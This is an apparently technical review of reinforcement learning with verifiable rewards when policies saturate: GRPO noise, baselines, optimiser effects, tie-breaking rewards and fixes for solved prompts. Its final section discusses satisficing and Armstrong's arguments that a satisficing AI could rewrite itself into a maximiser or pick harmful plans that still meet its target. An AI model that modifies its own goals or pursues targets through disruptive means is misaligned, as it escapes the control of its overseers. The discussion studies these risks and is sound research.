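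The Wright–Fisher equation predicts that the time to collapse grows in proportion to the batch size, which would mean about 19,000 updates for batches of 64. The simulation is consistent with that. However, the paper's formula for GRPO in its idealised simulation has no random term, so it isn't clear how strong the noise was. The noise term in the general equation doesn't depend on the advantage, so it has the same size whether the policy fails half the time or never. Continued drift at the reward ceiling is therefore an assumption of the model, and the model can't be evidence for it.

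*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives noise of the same form for groups of G responses, with a size proportional to the learning rate and to 1/√G. According to the paper, normalising the advantages changes the noise's strength by an "order-one, state-dependent factor". The factor may be of order one for a prompt of medium difficulty, but it can be close to zero near the ceiling, as the calculations below show.

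The comparison with genetics also overstates how quickly the rarer answer disappears under plain gradients. The Wright–Fisher equation applies noise directly to the probabilities. If each answer has its own score, a plain-gradient update applies the noise to the scores, which the softmax then converts into probabilities. The resulting random change in probability is half as large as the equation predicts at an even split, and about a fiftieth as large at 99 to 1. A policy can therefore drift away from an even split fairly quickly and then stay near 99 to 1 for a very long time.

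### Equal starts and arbitrary winners

Lochab and colleagues tested whether noise alone can make the policy collapse onto one correct answer. They used the simulation described earlier, in which three of 20 answers are correct, but started those three with equal probabilities instead of unequal ones. GRPO still collapsed onto one correct answer in all five runs. It was the same answer in three runs, and each of the other two in one run.

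If a policy draws nine responses from three equally likely answers, each answer comes up exactly three times in only 8.5% of groups. In the other groups, at least one answer comes up more than three times, and a GRPO update that rewards correct responses raises that answer's score the most. Sampling noise therefore determines which answer takes the lead, but much of the lead's later growth comes from the average update, which also widens leads when the answers start out unequal.

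Lochab and colleagues describe the collapse as irreversible once an answer's probability falls far below 1/K, where K is the number of responses in a group, because training then almost never samples it. A softmax policy never removes an answer completely, so recovery is possible in principle. But if a tied answer has a probability of 0.1% and the policy fails 0.1% of the time, only about one in 18,000 groups of eight responses would contain both that answer and a failure. GRPO can directly reward the rare answer only in such a group.

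If the simulation gave zero advantages to groups whose answers were all correct, as standard GRPO does, the winner must have emerged while the policy was still sampling wrong answers. The result therefore doesn't show that a policy keeps drifting after it stops sampling wrong answers.

### How the baseline changes the noise

Suppose a policy always succeeds and gives two tied answers equally often, each with its own score. If training uses the raw reward of 1 with no baseline, every sampled response raises its answer's score. The log-odds between the two answers move by +η or −η with equal probability. The policy keeps drifting because each sample changes it, even though the average change is zero.

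The average change in the log-odds is also zero when the split is uneven. At 9 to 1, each copy of the common answer shifts the log-odds by 0.2η toward that answer, and each copy of the rare answer shifts them by 1.8η toward the rare one. The common answer appears nine times as often, so the two effects cancel on average.

A group-mean baseline stops this completely for a policy that never fails, however unevenly a group happens to split between the two answers.

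If the policy fails occasionally, the noise returns in the groups that contain a failure. For example, if a GRPO group of eight has one wrong answer, the seven right ones might split five to two between the tied answers, and the update then pushes the policy toward the answer with five copies. In a group with k failures, the squared advantages of the correct responses add up to k, so the variance of the random push per response, averaged over many groups, is almost exactly the failure rate.

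The table shows the typical random push that one response gives to the log-odds between two equally common answers. A value of 100% means a push of size η, as happens when there is no baseline and the policy never fails.

| Method, with groups of 8 where relevant | 1% failures | 0.1% failures | No failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Group mean and standard deviation (GRPO) | 10% | 3.2% | 0% |
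| Group mean only (Dr. GRPO) | 3.4% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Learned value estimate, too low by 0.02 | 3.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| GRPO, checker rejects 1% of correct answers | 29% | 28% | 28% |

These percentages lead to very different amounts of drift. With no baseline and η at 0.1, the update averaged over a group of eight moves the log-odds by about 0.035 in a random direction. After 800 groups, these moves typically add up to a shift of 1.0, enough to turn an even split into 73–27. GRPO at a constant failure rate of 0.1% would need about 1,000 times as many groups to drift that far.

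In practice the failure rate would also fall during those groups, which weakens the noise further. With the same step size, and with all wrong answers treated as one, the noise that GRPO adds while the failure rate drops tenfold typically turns an even split into about 52–48. So noise on a single prompt has little influence late in training. Larger steps would increase the noise, and the speed of the collapse from equal starts suggests that Lochab and colleagues' simulation used fairly large ones.

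If the network that supplies PPO's baseline predicts 0.98 for a prompt on which the policy always earns 1, every response gets an advantage of 0.02. The resulting updates average to zero, but each one still pushes the policy toward the responses that happened to be sampled, with 2% of the weight of an advantage of 1. Many PPO implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. If every prompt in the batch is saturated, this rescaling can turn small prediction errors into advantages of ordinary size.

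Using a running average of past rewards as the baseline can leave even more noise. In the overtraining study's REINFORCE run, for example, responses in all-correct groups kept a large positive advantage. This noise may partly explain why removing all-correct groups preserved pass@256 in a related experiment in that study.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) works out a similar contrast for a different reward. There is no answer key, and the model is rewarded when its answer agrees with the majority of its own samples. With groups of three and no baseline, the average update comes entirely from unanimous groups, because the contributions from 2-to-1 groups cancel. Adding a group-mean baseline removes the unanimous groups' contribution, but the average update keeps the same form and direction and is two thirds as strong.

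### Noise from an imperfect checker

The last row of the table shows that a flawed checker can keep GRPO's noise going indefinitely. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, about 8% of all-correct groups of eight appear to contain a failure. Training then pushes hard against whichever tied answer the rejected response gave. If the checker rejects both answers equally often, these pushes cancel on average, but they still produce a random push of 28%. Improving the policy can't reduce it because the errors come from the checker.

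Rad and colleagues studied how such errors affect accuracy. They define J as the checker's rate of accepting correct answers minus its rate of accepting wrong ones. In their model, accuracy rises towards 100% whenever J is positive, and errors only slow the rise. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B with GRPO on Python problems and added artificial errors to the rewards. As in their model, accuracy on held-out problems improved when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

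These experiments measured whether answers were correct, not how the policy divided its probability among correct answers. A checker that makes a few random errors might reduce accuracy only a little and still cause a steady random drift between tied solutions.

### What the optimiser remembers

Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, and a running average of their squares. It moves each weight by the momentum divided by the square root of the second average. Common settings multiply the momentum by 0.9 at each step and the average of squares by 0.999.

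Momentum can move the policy after the gradient becomes exactly zero, but only briefly. It falls to 35% of its original size after 10 steps and to 0.5% after 50. In total, it moves the policy at most about nine times as far as the last step before the gradient became zero.

The average of squared gradients fades much more slowly. After 1,000 steps with no gradient, it is still at 37% of its earlier value. The next gradient of ordinary size then moves the weights about 1.65 times as far as it would have before. After 5,000 such steps the factor is about 11, and its upper limit is about 32. A single failure after many steps without a gradient could therefore cause an unusually large update.

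A gap of 1,000 steps requires every gradient in every batch to be zero, so a single unsolved prompt could prevent it. With batches of 1,024 responses, the failure rate would have to be below about one in 1.5 million for a run to have an even chance of 1,000 consecutive zero-gradient batches. Patel's run on changing facts stopped after ten such batches, when the average of squares would have fallen by only 1%.

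Adam's rescaling matters more when failures are rare but still occur. If only one batch in 100 has a gradient, the average of squared gradients settles at about a hundredth of its usual value, so each gradient moves the weights ten times as far. Random updates that are a hundredth as frequent but ten times as large produce the same typical drift over a long run. So if the whole training set is near the ceiling, Adam can largely undo the reduction in noise from having fewer mixed groups. This effect breaks down once the gaps between failures approach 1,000 steps. It also doesn't occur when only a few prompts are saturated, because the many unsolved prompts keep the average high.

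### Weight decay

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, weight decay shrinks the weights by one part in ten million per step, or 0.1% over 10,000 steps.

If the gaps between the model's token scores shrink by the same 0.1%, the rarer of two answers rises from a 10% share to 10.02%, and a failure rate of 0.1% rises to 0.1007%. The effect could be a few times larger if several layers compound it, but it would still be small. This agrees with the one-problem experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which adding weight decay made no clear difference.

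The estimate applies to AdamW, a common version of Adam that subtracts the decay separately. Some older programs add the decay to the gradient instead, and Adam then rescales it with the rest of the gradient. In a long run of flat batches, the decay would be the only gradient left, and Adam would magnify it until each weight moved by about the full learning rate at every step. Over 10,000 steps that adds up to 0.01, half the size of a weight of 0.02.

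### How other prompts change a solved one

Updates on unsolved prompts have none of these limits, because they come from ordinary differences in reward. They change weights that all prompts share, so they might make the answers to a saturated prompt more reliable, shift the balance between its tied solutions, or cause the policy to start failing on it.

Continuing to train on a solved prompt limits how far the policy's success rate on it falls. Suppose updates on other prompts lower the log-odds of success on the solved prompt by 0.25 per pass through the data. The policy also samples one group of eight responses to the solved prompt per pass, and any group that contains a failure raises the log-odds by 1. The two effects balance when a quarter of the groups contain a failure, which happens at a success rate of about 96.5%.

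If the training program permanently removes the prompt from the data, nothing corrects the decline. In this invented example, the success rate would fall from 99.9% to 87% after 20 passes and to 36% after 30, though interference need not push in the same direction for so long. How a program filters solved prompts therefore matters. DAPO keeps the correction because it discards all-correct groups rather than the prompt itself, so a group with a new failure still counts.

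Ding's paper gives a more detailed model of interference. Each problem has one setting of its own and one that it shares with all the others:

log-odds on problem i = own setting + λ · shared setting

Here λ is the strength of the coupling. With N problems, each problem's own setting receives 1/N of the training updates, while the shared setting receives all of them. A larger training set therefore gives a small shared bias more time to grow before the policy becomes confident on individual problems.

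Under the majority-vote reward, this bias can eventually make the model give the same answer to every problem. Ding's simulations show a sharp transition as N increases. If the model initially gives its preferred answer 62% of the time and λ is 0.2, the formula gives a transition at about 130 problems. Ding cites experiments by He and colleagues in which majority-vote training was stable with up to 128 problems and failed with 512 or more.

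Ding also trained a small Transformer. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse, and adding it back caused collapse again, which is good evidence for the mechanism in that setting. The theory ranked individual runs by risk, but its yes-or-no predictions were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

With a reliable answer key, training pushes back against new failures. But under a majority vote, a wrong answer earns the full reward once the policy gives it consistently. Ding's model predicts that problems the policy answers confidently suppress a small shared bias, while problems on which it is undecided amplify it. In the simple model with groups of three, the dividing line is where the policy gives its preferred answer 79% of the time. Saturated prompts are well above that line, so the main danger to them is a strong push from the unsolved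 prompts.

In the tool-calling runs by Liu and colleagues described earlier, most prompts that the model solved on every sample in one pass were also solved on every sample in the next. Some of the exceptions must be bad luck, because even a prompt with a 99% success rate produces at least one failure in 8% of groups of eight. High success rates also mostly persisted through RLVR in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*.

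Losses were much larger when the training task changed. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, training on instruction following almost eliminated the all-correct maths prompts. The maths checker played no part in that training, so new mistakes on those problems produced no corrective signal. Switching tasks is a more extreme change than removing solved problems from a maths training set, where the remaining problems still use many of the same skills.

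## What happens when another reward term breaks the tie?

Developers often add a smaller term to the correctness reward, such as a length penalty or a bonus for tidy formatting. This term has little influence on a prompt of medium difficulty, but it can determine almost the whole update on a saturated prompt, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, however small that spread is.

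### How a thousandth of a point takes over

In a GRPO group of eight correct answers with a small length penalty, the shortest answer might get a reward of 1.000, the next 0.999, and so on down to 0.993 for the longest. The mean is 0.9965 and the standard deviation is about 0.0023. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages run from +1.53 for the shortest answer to −1.53 for the longest. For comparison, correctness gives advantages of +1 and −1 in a group with four right and four wrong answers. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its length advantages stay within 0.0035 of zero.

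Making the penalty smaller doesn't help. A penalty ten times smaller shrinks both the reward differences and their standard deviation tenfold, so the advantages stay the same. They shrink only when the standard deviation is so small that the tiny constant added to it in the denominator matters.

A single wrong answer in the group makes length affect the advantage much less. If the eighth answer is wrong and earns 0, while the other seven earn 1.000 down to 0.994, the standard deviation is 0.33. The shortest right answer's advantage is then only 0.018 higher than the longest right answer's, compared with a gap of 3.06 in the all-correct group. A reward difference of 0.001 changes the advantage about 144 times as much when all eight answers are right.

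GRPO can therefore train a policy towards a lower total reward. For example, a policy might use a brief style and a careful style equally often. A correct answer earns 1.000 in the brief style and 0.999 in the careful one, but the brief style fails 2% of the time and the careful style 0.1%. The average reward is 0.980 for the brief style and 0.998 for the careful one.

With groups of eight, 92% of groups contain no failure, and almost all of these favour the brief style. They raise the log-odds of choosing it with an average strength of 0.43, while groups with a failure lower them with a strength of only about 0.01. The policy therefore moves towards the brief style, even though it fails 20 times as often as the careful style. Without the division, the average update would favour the careful style.

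### Extra rewards in real training

Yang and colleagues tested three added rewards, one at a time, on their set of saturated MATH problems: a rating from a pretrained reward model, another language model's rating of the reasoning, and a rating of how much a solution's approach differed from the others in its group. All three can produce non-zero advantages in a group where every solution is correct, and GRPO scales those advantages to the same typical size.

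A tie-breaker restores the learning signal, but how much it helps depends on what it rewards. For Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO on these problems averaged 38.7% over eight benchmarks. Breaking ties with the reward model raised the average to 40.2%, while the reasoning score lowered it to 38.2% and the diversity score lowered it to 35.1%, slightly below the untrained model's 35.8%. For Qwen3-1.7B, the reasoning score did best and the diversity score again did worst.

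Most evidence on length comes from runs in which the length reward reached its maximum before the correctness reward did. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B with one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was nearly at its maximum after about 100 steps. Correctness fell over those steps, then recovered. By then most answers were tied on length, so correctness determined which ones earned more reward.

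Once every answer fits within the 4,000-token limit, the length reward is also at its maximum, and shortening answers further doesn't increase it. A per-token penalty has no such cutoff, so it would still give different rewards to correct answers of different lengths.

Halving the weight of the length reward had little effect in a larger model. On AIME problems, the share of answers over the length limit changed by less than two percentage points, and it clearly rose only when the weight fell to a quarter. GRPO's division could explain part of this, since the weight cancels in any group whose answers tie on correctness. But Liu and colleagues' alternative method, GDPO, doesn't cancel the weight within a group and was similarly insensitive. They attribute the result to length being much easier to learn than correctness.

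A length reward that only correct answers could earn worked better. With GDPO, it raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. The condition stops a policy from earning the length reward with short wrong answers. It makes no difference when every answer in a group is correct.

A length term can also change behaviour that it doesn't measure. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a length penalty shortened the answers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The researchers repeated each setting with four random seeds. Their main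 reward came from a learned reward model, not a saturated checker, so the experiment doesn't show how strong this effect is when the reward is at its maximum.

### Normalising each reward separately

Standard GRPO adds the rewards together and then normalises the total. GDPO normalises each reward within the group first, multiplies each result by its weight, and adds them:

A = w₁ · A₁ + w₂ · A₂

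It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch.

An example with two answers and two rewards of 0 or 1 shows the difference. If one answer earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both, before the batch rescaling. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that adding rewards before normalizing them hides any trade-off that leaves their total unchanged.

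GDPO normalises each reward separately, so the weight on a secondary reward affects the advantages on a saturated prompt. With a weight of 1 for correctness and 0.01 for length, the all-correct group from the earlier example has advantages between −0.015 and +0.015 before batch rescaling. If half the groups in the batch have mixed correctness, rescaling widens this range only to about ±0.02. If every group is all correct, the spread across the batch is also 0.01, and rescaling brings the advantages back to ±1.53. GDPO therefore keeps the influence of the length reward small on a saturated prompt only while other groups in the batch have mixed correctness.

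A developer also has to put the small factor in the weight. If the factor is inside the length reward, as in the original example, the separate normalisation removes it and gives length its full strength on every prompt.

Rescaling across a batch lets solved prompts affect unsolved ones too. If 90% of groups have zero advantages and the program includes them when it measures the spread, the remaining advantages become about three times as large. Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, leave the zero-advantage groups out of the calculation and report that getting this setting wrong lowers accuracy.

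*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes another danger in adding rewards before normalizing them. If one reward tends to rise when another falls, their total may hardly vary within a group, and dividing by that small spread turns noise into large advantages.

Separate normalisation generally does better in experiments. *GDPO* compares the methods on a tool-calling task, where correctness scores ranged from −3 to 3 and correct formatting earned 1. Over five runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct followed the format in 76.3% of test answers after GRPO and 80.7% after GDPO. It never followed the format after GRPO without division by the standard deviation, possibly because the division had made the smaller format reward large enough to learn from. Dropping the division can therefore protect correctness from a minor reward, but it can also prevent the model from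 learning something the developer wants.

*Two is better than one* (2026) trained a model of similar size with one reward for its answers and format and another for its own certainty. Accuracy stayed at its peak when the rewards were normalised separately, but peaked early and then declined when they were combined before normalisation. Both setups used the same prompts, optimiser and random seeds.

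### Leaving solved groups out

DAPO avoids the problem through dynamic sampling. It draws a group of answers for each prompt, discards groups that are all correct or all wrong, and continues with new prompts until the batch is full. This adds no preference between correct answers, but it requires more sampling as more prompts become saturated.

If a run includes a secondary reward, such as one based on length, its effect depends on whether the filter checks correctness or total reward. A filter based on correctness removes all-correct groups, so the length reward can distinguish between correct answers only in mixed groups, where its influence is small. A filter based on total reward keeps any all-correct group whose answers differ in length, and GRPO then magnifies the resulting difference in reward as before.

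A simpler approach is to remove solved prompts before training. Kim and colleagues compared training on the whole MATH training set with training on only the 2,898 problems that their model solved at most 120 times out of 128. The average benchmark score rose from 40.6% before training to 40.9% with the full set and 41.7% with the harder problems. Both gains were small, but the harder set achieved the larger one with fewer than half as many prompts.

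### Starting from a failed attempt

Other methods look for failures that ordinary sampling rarely finds. One is failure-prefix conditioning, which produced the large gain on nearly solved problems described earlier. Kim and colleagues took one wrong attempt at each problem and cut it at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length. They had the model continue several times from each of the nine openings and kept the opening with a success rate closest to 50%. They then trained the model with Dr. GRPO on prompts that combined each problem with its chosen opening.

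The method didn't require a precise choice of opening. Average scores were 44.5% with a target success rate of 50%, 44.2% with 25% and 43.9% with 75%. Cutting every wrong attempt at half its length gave 44.3% and avoided the extra sampling needed to test nine openings. When improvement levelled off, Kim and colleagues collected new failures from the updated model and improved it further.

Adding the unsaturated MATH problems to the training set lowered the score from 44.5% to 42.3%. The researchers suggest that mixing the data diluted the benefit.

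The checker still rewards only a correct final answer, but abandoning earlier reasoning becomes useful when the model starts from a mistake. The trained model recovered better from wrong openings, but it benefited less than other models from correct ones. The method recovers information about failures, but it also makes the model somewhat more likely to abandon correct reasoning.

### Writing wrong answers on purpose

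Yang and colleagues obtained failures more directly, by adding an instruction to a saturated prompt that told the current model to produce an incorrect solution. They combined two such solutions with six correct ones and trained with GRPO as if all eight were answers to the original prompt. Each correct solution has an advantage of +0.58, and each incorrect one has an advantage of −1.73.

Another test used zero padding, which adds two or three imaginary zeros to the group's rewards but no wrong solutions. With two zeros, each of the eight real answers has an advantage of +0.5. Comparing the two methods gives some idea of how much the text of the wrong solutions contributes.

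| Training on saturated problems | Qwen3-1.7B average (%) | Qwen3-4B average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| GRPO, higher sampling temperature | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| GRPO, two zeros added | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, three zeros added | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| GRPO, two deliberately wrong solutions | 31.5 | 41.2 |

The deliberately wrong solutions produced the best average for both models. Zero padding helped the smaller model slightly, but padding with two zeros left the larger model below its untrained score. So rewarding correct answers more strongly was not enough.

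Small differences in the table are unreliable. The smaller model's score on GPQA, a set of science questions, ranged from 19% to 32% across methods, which alone can move the average by more than 1.5 points. Deliberate errors may also differ from the mistakes a model makes when it is trying to be right. If the model would almost never make those errors on the original prompt, training against them does little to directly lower the real failure rate. Any benefit then has to come through shared weights, for example if training against deliberate algebra errors also makes accidental ones less likely.

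### Fixed advantages for correct answers

Some methods update the policy even when every answer in a group is correct. *CAST* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) first assigns each answer in such a group an advantage of +1. It then compares each token's probability under a second copy of the model with its probability under the policy that wrote it. If the token is less likely under the copy, *CAST* flips the sign of that token's advantage.

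In an all-correct group, tokens that are more likely under the second copy than under the policy therefore get an advantage of about +1, and tokens that are less likely get one between −1 and −1.2. The checker sets the initial sign of the advantage, but the copy determines which parts of a correct answer become more common. This resembles a KL penalty towards the copy, except that the push stays nearly at full strength even when the two probabilities are almost equal.

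CAST raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on AIME 2024 to 24.6%, compared with 14.2% for GRPO, and on MATH-500 from 72.9% to 80.8%. CAST also changes how training treats mixed and all-wrong groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of all-correct groups. Li and colleagues also modified RLSD, an earlier self-distillation method, to update on unanimous groups, but they treat this version as exploratory.

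RL-ZVP uses the model's uncertainty instead of a second copy of the model. In an all-correct group, it gives each token a positive advantage that grows with the entropy of the model's choice. A token the model was certain about is barely reinforced, while a choice between two methods is reinforced more. The entropy is the same whichever method the model chose, so the update reinforces that method without evidence that it was better.

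### Rewarding variety among correct answers

A diversity reward explicitly favors some correct answers over others. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) added a score for varied wording and structure, partly so that rewards would still differ within a group of equally correct answers. Average accuracy on six tests rose from 74.9% with ordinary GRPO to 76.1% for a Llama-based model with 8 billion weights, but fell from 72.8% to 72.6% for a Qwen model with 7 billion. The diversity score increased on every test for both models, so the extra term reliably changed style but did not reliably change accuracy.

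The paper describes the diversity score as reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, but that guarantee doesn't cover this kind of term. Lamparth and colleagues note that when a model gives a single response, such shaping amounts to adding the same number to every response to a prompt. A diversity score varies between responses, so the best policy chooses the correct answer with the highest diversity score.

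UCPO, the method that Lochab and colleagues propose, aims for an even spread over all correct answers instead. Its objective for a prompt is

log Z − τ · KL(u‖q)

where Z is the success rate, q is how the policy currently divides its probability among correct answers, u is an even division, and τ sets the strength of the preference.

In practice, UCPO takes the advantages that GRPO gives to a group's correct answers and redistributes them. Each of n correct answers gets

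Aᵢ = n · A⁺ · ( (1 − τ)/n + τ · vᵢ / Σv )

where A⁺ is the usual GRPO advantage and vᵢ is inversely proportional to the answer's probability. If three correct answers have probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1 and τ is 0.5, they get 0.71, 0.93 and 1.36 times the usual advantage. The total is unchanged, but the rarest answer gets almost twice the push of the most common one.

Lochab and colleagues trained three models on about 10,000 competition problems without a KL penalty. The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks, with pass@1 before the slash and pass@64 after it.

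| Method | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (%) | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 / 74.8 | 47.4 / 79.7 | 34.1 / 68.4 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 41.6 / 75.0 | 48.0 / 81.7 | 31.4 / 69.0 |
| UCPO | 39.7 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO. Pass@1 stayed about the same for the two larger models and fell by two points for the smallest. The largest gain the paper highlights, 10 points on AIME 2024, amounts to three more problems out of 30.

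They also measured variety directly, as the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that don't appear in other correct solutions to the same problem. The average was 0.182 for GRPO, 0.215 for UCPO and 0.154 with an entropy bonus. The entropy bonus thus didn't spread the policy over different correct solutions in practice, although it would at the theoretical optimum.

One argument for an even spread is robustness. If some change makes one correct method unusable, a policy that uses two methods equally loses half its successes, while a policy with a 9-to-1 split could lose 90%. Lochab and colleagues prove that an even spread is best in the worst case. A developer who expects no such change might prefer the clearest or shortest solution.

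The formula also has a practical problem with long answers. The probability of a solution is the product of its token probabilities, so the probabilities of two ordinary solutions can differ by a factor of billions. Unless the program compresses these differences, the least likely solution in the group gets nearly all of the redistributed advantage. Longer solutions usually have lower probabilities, so the formula could favour length as well as originality.

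UCPO's objective is still higher for an even spread of correct answers when the policy never fails, but its advantage formula no longer moves the policy toward that spread. In an all-correct group, A⁺ is zero, so every advantage remains zero whatever the weights. As written, UCPO can spread out the correct answers only while the policy produces some wrong ones.

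## Is a policy at the ceiling a satisficer?

Calling a policy a satisficer is a claim about how it chooses, including what it would do if a higher reward were available. A long run of all-correct groups can't show whether that claim is true, because no reward above the ceiling was available during training.

### Simon's stopping rule

The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea of satisficing to describe how people make decisions. He wrote in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that he saw no evidence that people facing a complicated choice compare every option and pick the best. He proposed a simpler procedure, in which the decision-maker sorts outcomes into satisfactory ones, worth 1, and unsatisfactory ones, worth 0, and then looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of later research,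 defines the term as searching for an alternative that meets an aspiration level, without optimising.

Someone selling a house, for example, might treat any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Simon considered the objection that a rational seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of his replies was that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next. Another was that if each extra dollar matters less than the last, scoring satisfactory prices as 1 and all others as 0 may be a good enough approximation.

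The procedure also saves a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking only for clearly winning positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100.

Simon's scale of 1 and 0 has the same form as the reward in RLVR, but Simon's decision-maker applies the threshold itself and stops searching when an option meets it. In RLVR, the checker applies the threshold after the model has finished its response. The model may have no internal representation of the threshold and may not have searched at all.

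### Wanting enough and settling for less

Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, uses two invented characters to show that people can accept less than the best for different reasons. Suzy takes an option that is good enough because it gives her what she really wants. Mary wants as much as she can get but sometimes accepts less because of a competing consideration, such as another person's rights. Tucker calls Suzy a satisficer and Mary a "motivated submaximizer".

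Under Tucker's definition, a person satisfices with respect to some good if

- she aims, purely for its own sake, at a certain amount of the good that is less than the most she could get, and
- she chooses a suboptimal option that provides at least that amount, because she knows it meets this aim.

She must also know her options and how they rank, so that she isn't choosing out of ignorance. Someone who accepts less today to have more over a lifetime isn't satisficing, because her final aim is still to get the most.

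By this definition, a policy at the ceiling can't satisfice with respect to its reward, because satisficing means passing up a better option and no response earns more than the ceiling. The policy could satisfice only with respect to something that stops adding reward past some point. For instance, if a program earns full reward for passing 90 of 100 tests, a model might write one that passes 90 when it could write one that passes all 100.

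Tucker's definition also requires an aim, which is hard to establish for a language model. It is easier to test for a satisficing disposition, which is a tendency to stop seeking more once an outcome is good enough, even when more is available.

People often settle for less because holding out for more takes time and effort. *Acting and satisficing* (Tenenbaum, 2015) gives the example of a homeowner who may reasonably accept an offer of $150,000 instead of waiting for a better one. But if a buyer wrote down two offers, $150,000 and $160,000, taking the lower one would be irrational, other things being equal. The homeowner in the first case may be what Tenenbaum calls a local satisficer and a global maximiser. She settles for less money because she also values her time and peace of mind.

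### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

Writers on AI alignment became interested in satisficers because an agent that accepts a good enough outcome sounds safer than one that always seeks more. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer might not remain one. His example values paperclips and accepts any plan that produces at least nine on average, so a 90% chance of ten is enough.

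Suppose this agent can rewrite its own program. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If U is the utility and E the expected value, then

E[U, if a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer of U exists]

If some complicated plan would meet a satisficer's target, then turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the plan to its new self would also meet it. This assumes that other agents don't punish it for being a maximiser. For an agent that can easily modify itself, this may be the simpler route.

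A reader of the post supplied a case in which the agent has to change. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can turn down to get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, and her expected total would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She therefore has to rewrite herself as a maximiser to meet her target.

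Other readers replied that the limit belongs inside the utility function. It matters exactly where it goes:

min( E[paperclips], 9 ) or E[ min(paperclips, 9) ]

An agent with the first formula would be content with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. An agent with the second formula would assign almost no value to this gamble, because even a win counts as only nine paperclips.

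The second formula is a bounded utility function, and it answers Armstrong's first objection. If Sally counts ten paperclips as nine, her expected utility is 8.5 whichever prize she would take, so she gains nothing by rewriting herself. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that such an agent is already a maximiser of a bounded quantity. It might keep recounting its paperclips to become more certain that it has enough. A policy in training is in a similar position just below the ceiling, where it can improve only by failing less often.

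### What the agent does above the threshold

A bounded utility function is flat above its limit, so it gives an agent no reason to prefer making nine paperclips to making nine million. It also doesn't distinguish between two ways of making nine, even if one of them destroys a city. Armstrong raises this second objection in *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015). He writes that people picture a satisficer as an agent that makes the least effort and leaves the rest of the world alone, but that the definition allows many harmful behaviours.

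A reader of that post illustrated the problem with an agent that has to make ten paperclips. If the agent sees little difference between making them and making them while also killing everyone, it may take whichever plan its search finds first. A bounded agent might even build a maximiser. It has no use for extra paperclips, but it would have a reason to build an unlimited paperclip-making machine if that slightly raised the chance of getting the first nine.

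Armstrong listed properties that a well-behaved satisficer should have. For example, its existence should hardly affect agents with other goals, and it should not effectively resist an agent that works against its goal. Another reader suggested that a full description needs a utility function, a threshold and the order in which the agent considers its options. An agent that has to light a room should consider adjusting the curtains long before launching a satellite to block the sun. If the agent considers its options from least to most disruptive, the first acceptable one will also be modest.

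The closest thing to this order in a language model is the probability it assigns to each response. Those probabilities come from its earlier training and from the biases, penalties and noise described in the previous sections. The checker does not rank responses by how disruptive they are.

### Different policies, same reward

Suppose a developer trains a model to find errors in documents. The prompt states that five genuine errors earn full marks and that further errors earn nothing, so the reward is

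min(errors found, 5) / 5

At least three kinds of policy can earn the maximum. A maximiser lists every error it can find. A satisficer stops at five because the prompt says five is enough. A policy with a fixed habit lists five because it always writes five items, whatever the prompt.

If a document contains 12 errors, the maximiser lists all 12 and the other two policies list five. All three lists earn a reward of 1, so the reward would not make any of them more common. If every training document contained exactly five errors, the three policies could write identical lists, and the developer would be unable to tell from the training records which policy they had.

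Whether a policy is a satisficer depends on what it does when it could get more reward. A flat gradient depends on the rewards of the sampled responses, and the same flat gradient is compatible with all three policies.

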